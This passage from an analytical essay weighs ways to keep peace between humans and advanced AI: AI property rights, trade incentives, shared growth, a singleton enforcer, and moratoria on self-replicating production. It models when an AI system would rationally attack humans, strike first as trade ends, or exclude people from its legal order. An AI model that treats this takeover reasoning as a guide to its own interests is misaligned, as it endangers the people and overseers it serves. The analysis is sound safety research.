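| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Each side gets one unit more by attacking than by keeping the peace, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1 unit each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept the peace.

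Threats of punishment barely deter an AGI that expects to be deleted anyway. *AI Rights for Human Safety* also rejects a bare right not to be shut down. People could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems grew more capable, and it would benefit one side only at the other's expense. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would also fail, because nobody would be left to sue the side that broke it.

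Small contracts are easier to believe. People might give an AGI computing time in return for a cancer treatment, and a court could settle any dispute as it does for companies. Each exchange leaves both sides a little better off, and war would end all future exchanges. Let V be the value of that future trade to each side. Mutual peace is now worth 3 + V, so if V is greater than 1, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

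Fear can still start a war, because attacking remains the best answer to an attack. If p is the probability that the other side will keep the peace, peace is the better choice when

p × (3 + V) > 4p + (1 − p),

which simplifies to p × V > 1. If V is 2, each side must be more than 50 percent sure of the other. If V is 20, it needs to be only 5 percent sure. Large gains from trade therefore make peace possible between parties that hardly trust each other.

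For this to work, AI systems would also need property rights, so that they could keep what they earned, and the right to sue for damages. Salib and Goldstein think political rights such as voting are probably unnecessary. Once an AI system owns something, courts can fine it for fraud, violence or forbidden self-improvement. Pataphor wanted to go further and build a whole legal order that AI systems would prefer over conflict. He pointed to the European Parliament's 2017 idea of making some robots "electronic persons" who could be liable for damage. He also thought an AI system sure of its continued existence would have less reason to grow quickly.

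Rights could therefore reduce the number of attempts and give penalties some force. But courts could still punish only the breaches that someone discovered, and a few AI systems might want something that no lawful bargain could provide.

### When an AI system no longer needs trade

Salib and Goldstein expect human work to stay valuable for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 an hour from research and needs one hour for a repair that takes a person two. It would lose $1,000 of research income by doing the repair, so it gains by hiring the person at anything below $500 an hour, even though it is better at both jobs.

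The example assumes that the AI system's time is scarce. If it can run another copy of itself for $2 an hour, the copy can do the repair for $2, and nobody would pay the person more than $1 an hour. Comparative advantage still holds, but the wage may be too low to live on. How much people have to offer then depends on what they own, such as land, power stations and chips.

Self-replicating production would also reduce the value of those things, because an AI system with its own mines, energy and chip plants would have little to buy. The technology that makes a project hard to detect would therefore also make V smaller, when the rights proposal most relies on it. Herd's first objection, that property rights might only give an AI system time to prepare, is strongest in this case.

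The expectation that trade will end can be dangerous long before trade ends. Suppose trade brings an AI system 1 unit a year for exactly ten years, and a successful attack would bring it 3 units at any time. The system prefers peace at first, but would rather attack once fewer than three years of trade are left. People who foresee this have a reason to strike first. The AI system may expect that and strike earlier still, and the same reasoning can bring the war forward to the beginning. An uncertain end is safer. If trade has a 10 percent chance of stopping each year, then for as long as it continues, about ten more years of it lie ahead on average, and peace can last until trade stops.

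AI systems might obey the law even after they stopped needing people because, as pataphor argued, they would still have reason to fear one another. But a legal order can protect its members from each other and exclude everyone else. European settlers respected each other's land titles while they took land from the people already living there. AI systems' fear of one another gives people some protection if the systems cannot easily exclude people from the legal order, for example because people own shares in the same companies and use the same courts.

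### Sharing rapid growth

Drexler has also argued that very fast growth makes sharing cheap. World output is now roughly $110 trillion a year. If it became 1,000 times larger, 1 percent of it would give each of 8 billion people about $137,000 a year, and those who owned the other 99 percent would hardly notice the difference. At Binder's rate of one doubling every 1.2 years, that growth would take about twelve years.

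Growth can also make it less attractive to fight for a larger share. Suppose each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner. Peaceful growth by a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. Seizing a rival's equal share would add one more, but the owner might lose all ten if the attack failed. The owner would therefore fight only if the chance of failure were below about 9 percent.

By contrast, an AI system that values every extra unit equally, such as one that wants as many paper clips as possible, would attack if its chance of success were even slightly above 50 percent, however rich it already was. Growth also does little to calm people or governments who care about being ahead of others, because only one party can be the strongest. Drexler's argument therefore applies best to owners with ordinary human wants. Enforcers would still need to find the exceptions, which would have better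 machines because of the same growth that makes sharing possible.

Jacobstein's version of the claim is more modest. He expects cheap manufacturing to ease conflicts that come mainly from competition for resources, but adds that a country also needs education and the rule of law to be rich and secure.

### One enforcer stronger than all others

If nobody can be trusted not to expand, a single power could be strong enough to force everyone else to hold back. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can prevent any threat to its position. The singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. Herd prefers an arrangement of this kind, with either a single dominant power or a small fixed coalition.

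The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a limited version, the "AI Nanny", to buy time until people understood the technology better. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that life under such a system could stay much as it is now, with extra benefits such as cures for diseases. They rank this above a world that has successfully banned advanced AI.

They also say a first AI system might gain such power by succeeding in business, by negotiating so well that governments voluntarily united, or by strengthening a country already close to dominance. Another possibility is a reactive system that lets others build AI and steps in only to limit the harm. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that planning to use the first AI system to take over the world gives everyone a motive to militarise AI. That would worsen the first-mover dilemma well before any enforcer existed.

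Once established, the enforcer could tolerate missing many attempts as long as its own industry grew at least as fast as any hidden project. It would still have to search for some threats, such as engineered diseases, because they can kill millions of people without a large industry behind them.

Because signals between stars take years, the enforcer would need a copy of itself at each star with the power to act alone. Those copies would have to keep the same purpose for as long as the arrangement was supposed to last.

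Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution run by AGI could preserve its goals by storing them digitally and repairing damaged copies from intact ones. If it had ten copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of damage in a given year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 1 in 10²⁰. Over a million years, the chance of this happening would be about 1 in 100 trillion.

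Repairing a file does not settle how to apply it to situations nobody foresaw. The institution could keep the original AI system unchanged and ask it about new cases, but the system might be wrong. The calculation also does not cover a flaw that was in every copy from the start.

The main objection to a permanent enforcer is that it would preserve its own errors as reliably as it enforced its rules, and no outside power would be able to correct them. On average, a bad regime with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year lasts a century, and one with a one-in-a-million chance lasts a million years. An enforcer that defined "dangerous AI" too broadly could prevent useful technology for all that time, and one loyal to a tyrant could continue his policies after his death.

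The enforcer's founders could build in an expiry date or a procedure for changing its goals. An expiry date helps only if the enforcer obeys it, since by design nobody else could make it step down. A procedure for changing goals lets people correct mistakes, but a conspirator could take control of it. Requiring many independent groups to agree makes that harder, but also slows corrections. A small coalition might be less likely than a single ruler to abuse its power, provided no member could outgrow the others. Checking that would require the same monitoring as before.

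### Not building the technology, or waiting

The remaining option is not to build self-replicating production at all. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued against developing several technologies that might get out of control. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) records that the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium on molecular manufacturing.

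An advantage of a moratorium on self-replicating production over most bans is that nobody would have to give up anything they already own. Enforcers could watch for the first system instead of searching for thousands. Building it would probably take a large project with many suppliers, as Feynman expected even for his small Autofac.

A ban would be hard to define, however, because companies automate one task at a time, and each step raises closure a little without creating anything that looks like a replicator. A workable rule might require some essential stage to stay outside the automated system. For example, states could forbid full automation of lithography machine production and license every sale of the machines. Most industry could then become highly automated, but its chip supply could grow only as fast as licensed machines were delivered.

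Turchin and Denkenberger discuss closing chip factories, of which they counted about 200, to slow AI development. They doubt this would be enough, because existing computers may already suffice. Closing the factories should work better against physical expansion, since every new robot needs new chips. Turchin and Denkenberger also think that only a powerful world government could enforce a ban on self-improving AI, and that governments would create one only after a spectacular accident.

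Others think a halt could be more flexible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats compute as the main point of control, and argues that a halt should be designed with political support, the benefits of AI, and how to reverse the halt once safety is assured in mind. A moratorium on self-replicating production could likewise end once monitoring is good enough.

### Who would hold back

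Biology has a partial precedent. In 1974 scientists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the US National Institutes of Health then issued safety guidelines. Jacobstein notes that privately funded researchers voluntarily kept submitting their plans for review, and that the guidelines became looser with experience. But those researchers gave up little by waiting, whereas a country that held back would give up an economy doubling every year or two and would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

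Jacobstein fears that very strict rules would put only law-abiding countries at a disadvantage and drive research underground. He prefers to allow development under reasonable controls while building defences. He adds that treaties may become easier to verify if the inspectors have more advanced technology than those they inspect. A moratorium that held back the inspectors' tools but not a secret project would make verification harder, so it would need exceptions for sensors and other defences.

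Waiting would do the most harm to people who are poor or ill. About 60 million people die each year. If automated industry could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. The delay would save the same number of lives on average if it made a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people 0.075 percentage points less likely. If industry could prevent 10 percent of deaths, the reduction would have to be 0.75 points. These sums leave out the possibility that the delay would achieve nothing. They also leave out future generations, and counting them would favour caution.

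Robots and chips would keep improving during the moratorium, and AI systems could finish designing a replicating factory without building one. The first project to start after the moratorium ends, or to cheat just before then, might therefore grow much faster than it could have earlier. To prevent this, states would also have to restrict some design work, which is much harder to observe than construction.

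They would also need a way to tell when monitoring was ready. A trusted team could hide harmless practice projects to test whether inspectors found them. As with rechecking declared computing work, finding 300 in a row would suggest that inspectors missed fewer than 1 in 100 projects of that kind. Inspectors would have to find about 300,000 in a row to show that they missed fewer than 1 in 100,000, the standard for 1,000 independent attempts. No government would stage that many, so states could end a moratorium on this evidence only if they expected few attempts or accepted a higher risk.
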